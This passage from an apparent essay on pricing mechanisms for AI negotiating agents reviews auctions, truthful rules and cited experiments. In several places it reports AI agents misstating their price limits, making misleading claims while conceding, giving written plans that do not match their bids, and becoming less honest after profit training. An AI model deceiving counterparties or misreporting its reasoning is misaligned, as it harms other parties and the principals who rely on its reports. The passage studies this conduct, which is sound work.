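| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models bid too low in the sealed form. Their most common written plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which may explain the low bids. This strategy makes sense when the winner pays its own bid, but here it only risks losing the item.

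Zhu and colleagues also tried changing the instructions. Telling the agents that their bid decides whether they win, not what they pay, cut the average size of their errors from $3.20 to $1.95. Spelling out what happens after a winning or losing bid cut it to $1.29. Some plausible instructions made the errors larger. Asking agents to think about what the others would bid raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93, and telling them to be risk-averse raised it from $3.20 to $4.71. A principal that asks its agent to be careful could therefore make the agent's reports less accurate.

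The agents' explanations were a poor guide to their behavior. Their bids improved after the sentence about winning and paying was added, but none of the 600 plans they wrote with it repeated its point. Designers should therefore test the numbers agents submit.

The more capable models, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were off by an average of only 3 cents under the standard description. But when Zhu and colleagues described the same rule as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70. In many of its plans, it correctly worked out the best strategy for a different auction, in which the winner pays its own bid. With three bidders, that strategy is to bid two thirds of the item's value. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

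Results from markets without prices are similar. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rank five possible partners, such as schools or employers. One procedure was *deferred acceptance*, in which the side making the proposals does best by ranking honestly. In the markets most comparable to earlier human experiments, 95% of the models' rankings under it were truthful, compared with about 55% of people's. At least 99% were truthful under a simpler rule, in which participants pick in random order. Gemini's rate was mostly between 70% and 90% under *top trading cycles*, where honesty is also the best strategy but the procedure is harder to follow. The models often lied when lying could get them a better match.

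These results are encouraging for simple rules, but they may not carry over to the truthful version of sealed offers. The second-price auction is a standard textbook example, and Hoshino and colleagues noticed agents naming mechanisms and their best strategies without being told either. An agent is much less likely to have read about a rule with a $25 cutoff. Honesty is also best under that rule only on average, so the agent has to believe that the other side is honest and that the designer's prior is right.

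### Rules that make honesty obvious

People often misreport in truthful mechanisms too. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites a laboratory study of second-price auctions by Kagel and Levin in which 67% of bids were above the item's value, 27% were equal to it and 6% were below. GPT-4o tends to err in the opposite direction, with 81% of its inaccurate bids too low, so it is more likely to lose good deals than to overpay.

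The clock also helps people. Shah and colleagues estimate from published averages that the typical human error is 9.3% of the item's value with sealed bids and 3.5% with a clock that shows when rivals leave.

Shengwu Li proposed an explanation in 2017. He called a mechanism *obviously strategy-proof* if, at any point where an agent could first depart from honest play, the worst outcome of staying honest is at least as good as the best outcome of departing. Suppose the item is worth $70 to a bidder and the clock stands at $60. If the bidder stays and plans to leave at $70, at worst it gains nothing. If it leaves now, it is certain to gain nothing, so staying is obviously right.

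With sealed bids, an honest bid of $70 may also gain nothing, while a bid of $60 could win the item for $5. To see that honesty is still better, the bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids. Later experiments by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch traced the improvement to seeing the clock and seeing rivals leave, so Li's criterion may not fully explain it.

Li's test favors the simplest pricing rules. If a buyer that values an item at $70 accepts a fixed price of $50, the worst outcome is that the seller says no, and the buyer would never gain anything by refusing. The same holds for an agent answering a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A sealed Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism fails the test because the same buyer could report $60 and might still get the item for nothing. The truthful version of sealed offers also fails because honesty isn't even a dominant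 strategy there.

A designer can calculate how much misreporting would erase the more complex rule's advantage over a fixed price. If the buyer and the seller each shade their reports by $3.80, the effective cutoff rises from $25 to $32.60 and the expected gains fall to $12.50, the same as with a fixed price. GPT-4o's average error in the sealed auction was equivalent to almost $7 on the $0–$100 scale. If both agents shaded by that much, the rule would do worse than a fixed price. The fixed price is the safer choice unless tests show that the agents each shade by less than $3.80.

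### Why a strong bargainer may stay out

Economists call a mechanism voluntary if nobody expects to do worse under it than with no deal. Such a mechanism can still fail to attract people who expect to do better by haggling. These may include parties with a better model, more information or a reputation for never backing down.

Suppose that, without the mechanism, the seller can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It gains $8.33 per meeting on average, and the buyer gains $4.17. Under the truthful version of sealed offers, each would gain $7.03, which raises the total but leaves the seller worse off.

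Sellers that already know their limits prefer the mechanism to making an offer only if those limits are below about $15. A seller with a $10 limit expects $21.13 from the mechanism and $20.25 from an offer, so it would join. A seller with a $40 limit expects $6.13 from the mechanism and $9.00 from an offer, so it stays out.

Buyers can work this out too, and then the mechanism unravels.

1. If a seller joins, buyers infer that its limit is below $15.
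2. A report of $40 is enough to trade with any such seller, so a $60 buyer now reports $40. It pays about $32 on average instead of $39.
3. At these lower prices, even a seller with a limit of $0 expects only $22 from the mechanism, compared with $25 from making an offer, so it stays out as well.

Every seller ends up refusing to join, so a refusal reveals little. In practice, a party may also refuse because it doesn't trust the software or wants to keep its limit secret, so a refusal is weak evidence that it plans to bluff.

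The parties can avoid the unraveling by choosing the mechanism before either knows its limit. The seller then expects to lose $1.30 per meeting by giving up its offer, and the buyer expects to gain $2.86. If the buyer pays the seller $2 per meeting to join, both are better off. A marketplace could also require the mechanism for all trades, which works as long as the stronger side has no good alternative.

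### When only one side is honest

An agent that reveals its limit outside a well-designed mechanism can lose almost everything to a partner that lies. Stuart Armstrong's *Lying in negotiations* gives a short proof. Suppose two players agree on a formula that turns their stated preferences into an outcome, and one player is honest while the other lies and knows the honest player's preferences. The liar can work out which outcomes the formula could produce, pick its favorite, and claim the preferences that lead to it.

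For example, suppose a seller honestly reports a limit of $40, a buyer would pay up to $70, and a formula sets the price at the midpoint of the two reported limits. If the buyer is also honest, the price is $55. If it instead claims a limit of $42, the price is $41, and it gets $29 of the $30 in gains from trade. It can get any price above $40 by choosing which limit to claim.

The choice of formula limits the damage from a false report. Under the truthful version of sealed offers, the buyer must report at least $65 to get a deal, so lying can lower its price only from $53.33 to $51.67. Under a fixed price, its report cannot change the price. Armstrong notes that formulas that are hard to exploit tend to lose gains from trade.

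He lists three other responses. The honest player can try to discover its partner's real preferences, for instance by inspecting its code or history, and refuse to trade with partners that make this difficult. It can hide its own preferences, with help from mediators or cryptographic protocols, so that the liar has to guess them. Or it can deal with many partners at once, because a liar is unlikely to exploit all of them with one false story.

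### Making honesty pay

Decent people can also bluff because they fear being the only honest party. Dees and Cramton (1991), in *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier*, argue that people see moral obligations as depending on trust that others will follow the same rules. When negotiators have no grounds for that trust, they feel less bound to be honest about what they would accept.

Cramton and Dees (1993), in *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation*, look for ways to make honesty safe. They imagine a world called Metopia, whose inhabitants are rational, care only about their own material welfare and feel no guilt. Even there, people wouldn't lie all the time. The possibility of lies makes everyone doubt true statements, so even potential liars have a reason to support safeguards. Metopians would check claims before relying on them, write contracts that enforce honesty, and make information about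 people's reputations easier to get.

A negotiator's limit is harder to verify than the quality of a product. A buyer can hire an inspector for a house, and many buyers can share the cost of testing a standard refrigerator. Evidence of a limit is sometimes available, but it is indirect. Cramton and Dees mention a home seller who has taken a job in another part of the country and put down a deposit on a house there, which suggests that he is eager to sell. A rug dealer's past sales similarly show how low a price he will accept. Software agents could collect such evidence with little effort, but it rarely identifies an exact limit.

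Reputation has a similar weakness, because lies about a limit are rarely discovered. One exception is when a buyer insists $50 is its maximum and then pays $60 elsewhere for the same item. A marketplace could notice this in its records, but only if the buyer can't return under a new name.

*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) builds this condition into a model of repeated sales. An offer above the buyer's cap damages the relationship even if the buyer rejects it, provided the buyer can attribute it to a lasting identity. A seller may then hold back to protect future sales, but not if it cares only about today's profit or can reset its identity. Reputations therefore need to belong to principals, who are harder to replace than their agents.

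### Reopening talks after a refusal

Suppose both sides have joined and honestly reported their limits, $60 for the buyer and $50 for the seller. Under the truthful version of sealed offers, these limits lead to no trade. A price of $55 would leave each side $5 better off, and the rule itself doesn't stop them from talking again.

Of every 100 meetings, 72 end in a refusal, and in 22 of those the parties could have made a worthwhile deal. The $60 buyer also learns from the refusal that the seller's limit is above $35. If the buyer can make one more offer, its best choice is $47.50, which earns it $2.40 on average. That offer would start the agents haggling, even though the $50 seller would turn it down.

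The main harm comes earlier, when agents report their limits expecting a second chance to trade. Suppose a buyer with a $60 limit knows that it can make one final offer if the rule blocks a trade, and that sellers report honestly and accept any price above their limits. If the buyer reports $60, it expects to gain $7.69 in total. It expects to gain more by reporting $35 and then offering $35 if the rule blocks the trade.

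- The rule matches it with sellers whose limits are at most $10. This happens in 10% of meetings, at an average price of $30, and adds $3.00 to its expected gain.
- Sellers with limits between $10 and $35 accept the final offer of $35. This happens in 25% of meetings and adds $6.25.

The total is $9.25. The buyer trades with sellers with limits up to $35, the same sellers it would have traded with if it had been honest and the refusal had been final. The second chance therefore recovers none of this buyer's lost deals and only lowers the price it pays.

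Sellers that expect refusals to be reopened will overstate their limits or hold out for a better final offer. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit applies to the mechanism and the later talks as one bargaining procedure, so in equilibrium the two together can't achieve more than $14.06 per meeting. The parties therefore can't gain on average from expecting refusals to be reopened, even though they can gain from reopening a particular one.

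A fixed price has the same problem. At a price of $50, worthwhile deals fail in 25 of every 100 meetings, and the parties may give up as much as $50.

### Deposits, binding code and exclusivity

A deposit can deter two sides from trading privately after the rule has blocked their deal. Suppose each side puts down $12.50 and loses it if they later make a private deal, which would then cost them $25 together. If both reported honestly, their deal was blocked because they had less than $25 to gain, so trading privately is no longer worthwhile.

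The deposits also restore the incentive to report limits honestly. With combined deposits of D dollars, up to $25, the buyer in the example does best by reporting $35 + D, so at $25 its best report is its true limit of $60.

However, somebody has to discover the private deal. If the marketplace catches only one in twenty such deals, the deposits have to total $500 for an item worth at most $100. The marketplace also has to decide whether a later sale broke the agreement, for instance when the buyer purchases through a subsidiary.

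The mechanism also needs to bind the parties to completed deals. When a $40 seller and a $70 buyer trade at $53.33, the seller can infer the buyer's limit from the price. It could refuse to deliver and demand $69. Under this rule, neither side can gain more than $50 by such a demand, so a $50 deposit from each is enough to deter it. Alternatively, a program could hold the money and the title to the item before the rule runs, and transfer both if the result is a trade.

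Code can also hold an agent to its report. Albayaydh and Zhao propose an auction format in which each bidder cryptographically commits to its bid before revealing it.

Code is much less effective at preventing a new negotiation. A principal can program its agent never to reopen talks, then phone the other side or send a different agent. Xie's model excludes this problem by assuming that principals can't easily override their agents' instructions after the agents receive private information. Binding code also enforces mistakes, so if an agent has misread its mandate, its principal may have to complete a purchase it never wanted.

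A third option is exclusivity, a promise by both sides not to deal with each other outside the mechanism for, say, a month. It ties up no money, but if the buyer's limit rises from $60 to $90 the next week, the promise blocks a deal worth $40. The marketplace could let them use the mechanism again, but frequent retries would bring back the incentive to start with a greedy report. A broader promise to trade only on one marketplace would also let that marketplace raise its fees.

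For standard goods, hiding the parties' identities until they have a deal may be easier than any of these measures, because a refused buyer doesn't know which seller to contact. This fails when only one firm makes the part the buyer needs.

### Proof of the rule and proof of the value

Secure hardware can prove which code an agent ran, but principals may want to know more. Xie distinguishes *execution attestation*, which shows that the agent followed its promised rule, from *signal attestation*, which shows what information the agent had received about the item's value.

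In Xie's model, a seller's agent and a buyer's agent both estimate what an item is worth to the buyer. With one set of Xie's numbers, scaled up to dollars, the item is equally likely to be worth $100 or $300. Each agent receives a high or low signal, which is right 78% of the time for the seller's agent and 72% of the time for the buyer's. If the seller's signal is high and the buyer's is low, and each agent uses only its own signal, the seller's agent estimates $256 and the buyer's agent $156.

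Both principals have told their agents that the buyer should keep 20% of the value. Under this shared fairness rule, the seller's agent asks for $205 and the buyer's agent will pay at most $125, so they can't agree.

Execution attestation would prove that the seller's agent left the buyer 20% of its own estimate. This would rule out a hidden markup but wouldn't settle their disagreement about the item's value. Signal attestation would prove that the seller's signal was high. The buyer's agent could combine that signal with its own low one, raise its estimate to $216 and pay up to $173. It would then accept an offer of $170 but still reject $205.

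Neither proof establishes what the item is worth. The seller's signal is wrong 22% of the time, so an authentic record of it can still mislead. An authentic record of a price limit can mislead too, as with the false mandates described earlier, so the pricing rule still has to give principals a reason to report honestly.

Execution attestation can still improve the numbers principals choose. In another of Xie's examples, a buyer that can't check the seller's rule tells its agent to demand at least 25% of the item's estimated value, and the seller lets its agent charge whatever earns the most. When attestation makes the seller's promise of restraint credible, the seller restrains its agent and the buyer lowers its demand to 5%. On the same dollar scale, the seller's payoff rises from $85 to $110 before the cost of attestation. The result depends on Xie's assumption that, without attestation,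 the seller gets only a fifth of the long-term benefit of restraint.

A similar effect is likely with pricing mechanisms. A buyer that fears a platform will leak its limit has a reason to report a lower one, and proof that the code keeps the limit secret removes that reason. Signal attestation is riskier for buyers. Xie points out that sellers may provide too much of it, because proof of a high signal can justify a higher price without creating more trade.

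## Testing a mechanism against agents that bargain freely

Even when a marketplace gets honest reports and binding results, its operators still have to show that its rule does better than letting the agents haggle. In laboratory experiments, people who talk before they bargain can beat the second best, the largest gains from trade that the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit allows. In most tests, language models that haggle freely close more than 90% of worthwhile deals. Most of these apparent breaches of the limit come from settings where it rules out few worthwhile deals or doesn't apply, and the rest depend on agents that accept less than they could get.

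### What a fair test compares

A fair test runs both the rule and free bargaining on the same pairs of limits, because random variation in the limits can easily hide the difference between the two. In the running example, the truthful version of sealed offers beats a fixed price of $50 by an average of $1.56 per meeting, while the possible gains from a meeting range from nothing to almost $100. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about 250 meetings if both rules are applied to the same pairs, or about 3,700 meetings per rule if each gets its own random pairs.

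The pairs should include some in which the seller's limit is higher than the buyer's, so that no price suits both. Two agents that agreed to everything would close every worthwhile deal, but if limits were spread evenly from $0 to $100, their bad deals would destroy as much value as their good deals created.

The main score should be the share of the first-best gains from trade, measured in money, that the mechanism captures. The percentage of worthwhile deals closed is easier to collect but can mislead. The best rule in the running example closes only 56% of worthwhile deals but captures 84.4% of the gains, because the deals it misses would have produced only small gains.

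The test should also record how the two principals split the gains, since a procedure can raise the total while leaving one side worse off. It should count false statements about limits separately from shaded offers. A judge that reads only the messages will miss an agent that writes politely but makes extreme offers. One side should also face an opponent trained to exploit it, because firms will eventually build such opponents.

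Marketplaces can run such comparisons on real trades. In May 2016, eBay's German site began letting buyers attach a 250-character message to an offer made on the website, but not to one made on a phone. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) used this difference to study how communication affects bargaining. A marketplace could similarly introduce a pricing rule for only some of its users.

### How people do

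*The Sealed Bid Mechanism* (Radner and Schotter, 1989) reports experiments in which people bargained through sealed offers, without talking, and captured much of the available gains from trade.

In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002), people could talk before they submitted their offers. Efficiency rose above that of the best equilibrium, especially when the players met face to face. Many pairs agreed in conversation on a single price that reflected both players' limits, and then both submitted it.

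Suppose the seller's limit is $50 and the buyer's is $60. In the equilibrium without talk, the seller asks $58.33 and the buyer offers $48.33, so they don't trade. If they first tell each other their limits, they can both write down $55. Neither then gains by changing its offer, since a buyer that wrote $54 would lose the trade. But during the conversation, the buyer could claim a limit of $52 and lower the agreed price to $51. The extra trades depend on people reporting their limits honestly more often than their own profit would justify.

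McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, in *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining*, compared face-to-face talk, written messages and no communication in the same kind of game to find out how communication helps people do better than theory predicts. The difference between talking and writing matters for AI agents, which normally communicate only in writing.

People can also keep bluffing when honesty would serve them better. Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, studied a sealed-offer game with a bonus for reaching a deal. A buyer that offers a dollar less than the item is worth to it saves 50 cents if the deal goes through but loses the bonus if it fails. With a large enough bonus, honesty is the best choice whatever the other side does. An earlier experiment had found that the bonus made bargaining more efficient, yet people kept shading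 their offers. A designer who replaces haggling with a truthful rule therefore can't assume that the people who write the mandates will stop bluffing.

Bargaining looks worse outside the laboratory. Larsen's *The losses from failed negotiations* explains that most empirical studies assume bargaining is efficient, because a researcher who sees a negotiation fail usually can't tell whether a deal was possible. Larsen found a way to estimate this for American used-car dealers, who trade millions of cars wholesale each year. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2014) reports that 17–24% of negotiating pairs failed to trade although both could have gained, and that these lost deals cost 12–23% of the possible gains.

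The second best in that market was close to the first best, and actual bargaining fell short of both. Private limits alone therefore don't explain the losses, and a good rule could in principle recover much of them. This evidence for a mechanism is stronger than the laboratory evidence against one, because the dealers were experienced and bargained over their own money. But the estimate depends on private limits that Larsen had to infer.

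### How many deals language models close

Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, ran an early test with two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Each side's limit was one of ten amounts from $1,000 to $1,900, and the agents held ten conversations for each of the 100 combinations. Neither agent knew anything about the other's limit. When the buyer's limit was higher than the seller's, they reached a deal 91.8% of the time and achieved 92.7% of the possible gains.

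The failures came from overreaching. In one conversation, a seller whose minimum was $1,000 turned down an offer of $1,050 and asked for $1,200. The buyer, which could pay at most $1,100, left.

Deng and colleagues compare their agents' 92% with a theoretical ceiling of about 74%, while noting that the settings are not directly comparable. That ceiling is Blumrosen and Mizrahi's worst case, which applies to specially constructed priors. The same agents would look even more impressive against the worst case of one half that Liu, Qin and colleagues proved in 2026.

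The proper benchmark is the second best for the limits used in the test. With ten equally likely limits on each side, a trade with a gap of g hundred dollars adds 2g − 9 hundred dollars to the mechanism's budget, so trades with gaps of $400 or less run a deficit. To balance the budget while losing as little of the gains from trade as possible, the designer gives up every trade with a $100 gap and 30% of those with a $200 gap, which leaves 91.6% of the first best. The agents were one percentage point above this benchmark instead of 19, and that point could be due to chance, since a worthwhile deal was possible in only 450 conversations.

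The agents also reached this result partly by breaking a condition of the theorem. About 5% of the pairs with no mutually acceptable price made a deal, so at least one agent in each of those pairs accepted a price beyond its limit. Deng and colleagues had repeated in the instructions that the limit was absolute, because earlier versions of the agents had treated it as a target.

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), a group based mainly at Yale, ran a much larger test with hidden limits on both sides in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. Five models each played both buyer and seller against every model, including themselves. Each of the 25 pairings bargained over the same 600 items, 400 of which allowed a worthwhile deal, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Agents made binding offers through a separate command, which distinguished them from prices mentioned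 in messages. They closed between 86% and 98% of the worthwhile deals, depending on the model and its role.

A simple rule would also do very well on these limits. For an item whose past prices ran from $100 to $200, the researchers drew the seller's limit from $60–$90 and the buyer's from $40–$210. Every seller would accept a fixed price of $90, which captures 98.4% of the possible gains, compared with 98.9% for the second best. Either rule would close only about 89% of the worthwhile deals. OpenAI's o3 closed 98% as a buyer, more than the second best would, but the additional deals are worth hardly anything.

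The groceries in the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues were easier still. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was always at or below $2.10 and the buyer's was always at or above it. Every trade could have been completed at a fixed price of $2.10 without any messages, but most of the models took four rounds or more when neither side knew the other's limit.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studies a harder contract with less private information. A manufacturer and a retailer bargain over a quantity and a total payment, and only the retailer knows whether demand will be high or low. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba held 9,840 negotiations under various conditions. In the main experiment, they agreed 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible gains. Rational bargainers would achieve essentially all of the gains in this game, so the agents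 fell short of equilibrium.

They were also slow, taking 2.98 rounds on average compared with 1.25 in theory. If each round of delay shrinks the gains at the rates stated in the agents' instructions, they keep 66% of the possible gains, compared with 96% in equilibrium. A round takes software only seconds, so Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test rather than a real loss. A more practical problem is that the weakest model from each company accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, though the strongest models never did.

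| Study | Who has private information | Result of free bargaining | Attainable in equilibrium on the same terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Both | 92.7% of gains | 91.6% of gains |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Both, in separate ranges | 97.5–100% of gains | 100%, with a fixed price |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Both | 86–98% of worthwhile deals | 98.9% of gains from 89% of worthwhile deals, for the $100–$200 item |
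| Liang and Xu | Buyer only | 95.4% of gains | Nearly 100% of gains |

None of these studies ran a truthful mechanism alongside the haggling, so the last column comes from theory.

### Why beating the second best does not refute the theorem

Two completely honest agents that split the difference capture all the gains from trade. This is consistent with the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which applies only to behavior in equilibrium. These agents aren't in equilibrium because, as an earlier example showed, a buyer who values the good at $70 and faces honest sellers does better by reporting $46.67.

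A result above the second best is therefore a sign that at least one side could have earned more. A tester can check this directly by holding one agent's strategy fixed and searching for the other agent's best reply.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models with TERMS-Bench, which replaces the opponent with a program whose rules the tester knows completely. The program has a hidden limit, a degree of urgency and a bargaining style. A language model puts the program's decisions into words but can't change them. Every model faced the same 1,800 situations, and in a third of them no deal was acceptable to both sides. Because the program's behavior is known, the researchers could calculate the best strategy against it.

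All the models except GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95% of the worthwhile deals overall and almost never made a deal when none was worthwhile. But their earnings varied widely. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the deals and took 52% of the possible gains for its principal, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and took 69%. Even the best models earned only about 77% of what the ideal strategy would have earned.

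Better information about the opponent often didn't help. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities of the opponent's possible limits, urgency levels and styles each round closed only 1% of its gap to the ideal strategy. All 13 models also earned less when the opponent's messages reflected its real bargaining style than when the messages revealed nothing about it. Friendly messages led them to concede too much, and pressure made them brittle.

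These agents were far from playing best replies. Their high deal rates came more from willingness to concede than from honesty, since the agents in the grocery experiment made misleading claims about their limits even as they conceded.

### Would it survive training for profit?

If agents close deals because they concede too easily, their principals have a reason to change them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to increase its own profit. When a trained buyer knew both its own limit and the seller's, it pushed an untrained seller's price down by 45% of the gap between the two limits. Training the seller instead raised the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. With the second method, the average price exceeded the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average.

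The trained agents also became less honest, by 0.35 points for buyers and up to 0.72 for sellers on the 0-to-4 scale, even though nobody had rewarded deception. In the example the researchers reproduce, the messages stayed bland and almost unchanged while the price offers moved past what the other side could afford, so a marketplace that checked only for false statements would have missed most of the harm.

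When the buyer and seller had the same training, they didn't return to an even split. The seller gained at the buyer's expense, and they closed fewer deals. The loss reached 14% of the possible gains in some conditions.

Bergemann and colleagues found that the effect depends on what the training rewards. They first trained two small models to imitate negotiations by DeepSeek-R1. This roughly doubled the models' share of the gains per deal, but the larger model, as a seller facing GPT-4.1, closed only 49% of worthwhile deals, down from 97%. They then trained the models by trial and error against GPT-4.1. The deal rate rose to 99%, but the models lost the larger share they had gained from imitation.

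They trace this reversal to the reward. An agent earned nothing whether it walked away or accepted a loss, so training taught it to close deals. As a seller facing an opponent it hadn't met in training, the smaller model accepted a loss in 6.5% of hopeless cases. A company that cares about profit would correct this reward, and its agents would probably become more selective again.

Companies can also make an agent bargain harder without training it. Liang and Xu told each agent how heavily to discount the future, and these instructions accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the split. A company can tell its agent to act patiently even if delay hurts the company. When both sides do this, part of the advantage cancels out and the bargaining takes longer.

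The evidence on training comes from small models and a few opponents, and better training might produce agents that find more deals. But the experiments give little reason to expect agents to keep agreeing as easily as they do today. By contrast, an opponent trained for profit can't change a fixed price, and under a truthful rule it earns the most by reporting its true limit.

### Project Deal and the price of a weaker agent

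Free bargaining also rewards whoever has the better agent. In the Yale experiment, o3 as a seller opened at about three times its lowest acceptable price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. On average, o3 took 77% of the gains from trade. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accommodating buyer, kept 24% and closed the fewest deals. As a buyer, o3 talked GPT-4.1 into selling at a loss in 11.5% of the cases where no price could have benefited both sides.

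Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether this carries over to real possessions. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents then traded on Slack without consulting them. The owners exchanged the goods from one run, in which the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Three other runs took place in parallel, with the same people and items. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

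A difference of about $2.50 per deal adds up to about $14 per person at roughly five deals each, as in the real run. The participants didn't notice the difference, and they rated the two models' deals as equally fair. In the mixed runs, 28 people were represented once by each model, and 11 of them preferred the results Haiku got them. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices or sales, possibly because colleagues were trading cheap items in a friendly market.

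A principal can't protect itself just by buying the most capable agent. Liang and Xu found that Qwen3-Max, one of the three strongest models in their experiment, kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to the strongest models from other companies. When models bargained against copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models and 70% with Alibaba's.

A fixed rule would remove the part of the advantage that comes from haggling over price. If the marketplace had set the bike's price at $50, both Opus and Haiku would have sold it for $50 or not at all. A stronger model would probably still make more deals, because an agent would still have to find a partner and understand what its principal wants from an interview of less than ten minutes.

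The marketplace would also have to choose the price, and it is unlikely to have had a reliable prior for items such as the 19 ping-pong balls or the hand-painted jack-o'-lantern on offer. If it let sellers name their prices, the stronger model's judgment would matter again. In one case, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and several interested buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and settled for $35. When several buyers want the same item, an auction can set the price and make the opening demand much less important.

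Project Deal's design would suit a direct test of these points. A fifth run could apply a pricing rule to the same people and items, since the interviews already asked what people would pay or accept. Comparing it with the earlier runs would show how much of the $2.68 and the $2.45 the rule removes and how many deals it prevents.

### The case for tolerating bluffs

Some philosophers doubt that bluffing about a limit needs to be eliminated. In *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, Strudler (2023) gives such lies a qualified defense, arguing that negotiators knowingly take the risk that the other side will lie about its limit. A seller that hears "I can't go above $55" knows that such statements are often false and can bargain accordingly. Strudler rejects the older argument that negotiators, like poker players, have consented to being bluffed.

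Strudler also considers these lies useful. A bargainer that states its limit directly, like the buyer that reveals it would pay $70, invites exploitation. A false but conventional figure lets it signal roughly what price the two sides might agree on without revealing that limit. If the seller understands the convention, the two can move closer in steps and reach an agreement they might otherwise have missed.

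Dees and Cramton answered an early version of this argument in *Deception and Mutual Trust*. They define deception as an attempt to create or support a false belief. If experienced negotiators all read "$55" as "around $70", the statement is false but deceives nobody, so its usefulness as a signal doesn't justify real deception. They also worry that Strudler's defense reduces the moral pressure to find ways to increase trust, as a truthful mechanism is meant to do.

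In *A Lie Is a Lie*, Sherwood goes further and argues that lying in a negotiation is as wrong as lying anywhere else. He rejects five excuses, including consent, self-defense and the duty to serve a client. The last is the excuse a company would most likely offer for its AI agent. If Sherwood is right, an agent's duty to its principal doesn't make its lies more acceptable.

Strudler's defense fits AI agents poorly in one respect, because it relies on a listener who knows the risk and discounts what it hears. In the grocery experiment, agents that didn't know the other side's limit scored between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity when they faced an agent that knew theirs, on a scale where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to believe them. The people agents bargain for may know even less about the risk, since Project Deal's participants never saw how much the choice of agent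 had cost them.

The claim that bluffing helps the parties find deals is easier to test, because an experimenter can have them bargain without messages. Liang and Xu repeated their main experiment with numerical offers only. The broad pattern of efficiency and reliability held, but the split of the gains changed. Buyers represented by GPT-5-mini, for instance, got 51% of the gains, up from 42% with conversation. For these agents, unlike the people in the experiment by Valley and colleagues, conversation mainly moved money from one principal to the other.
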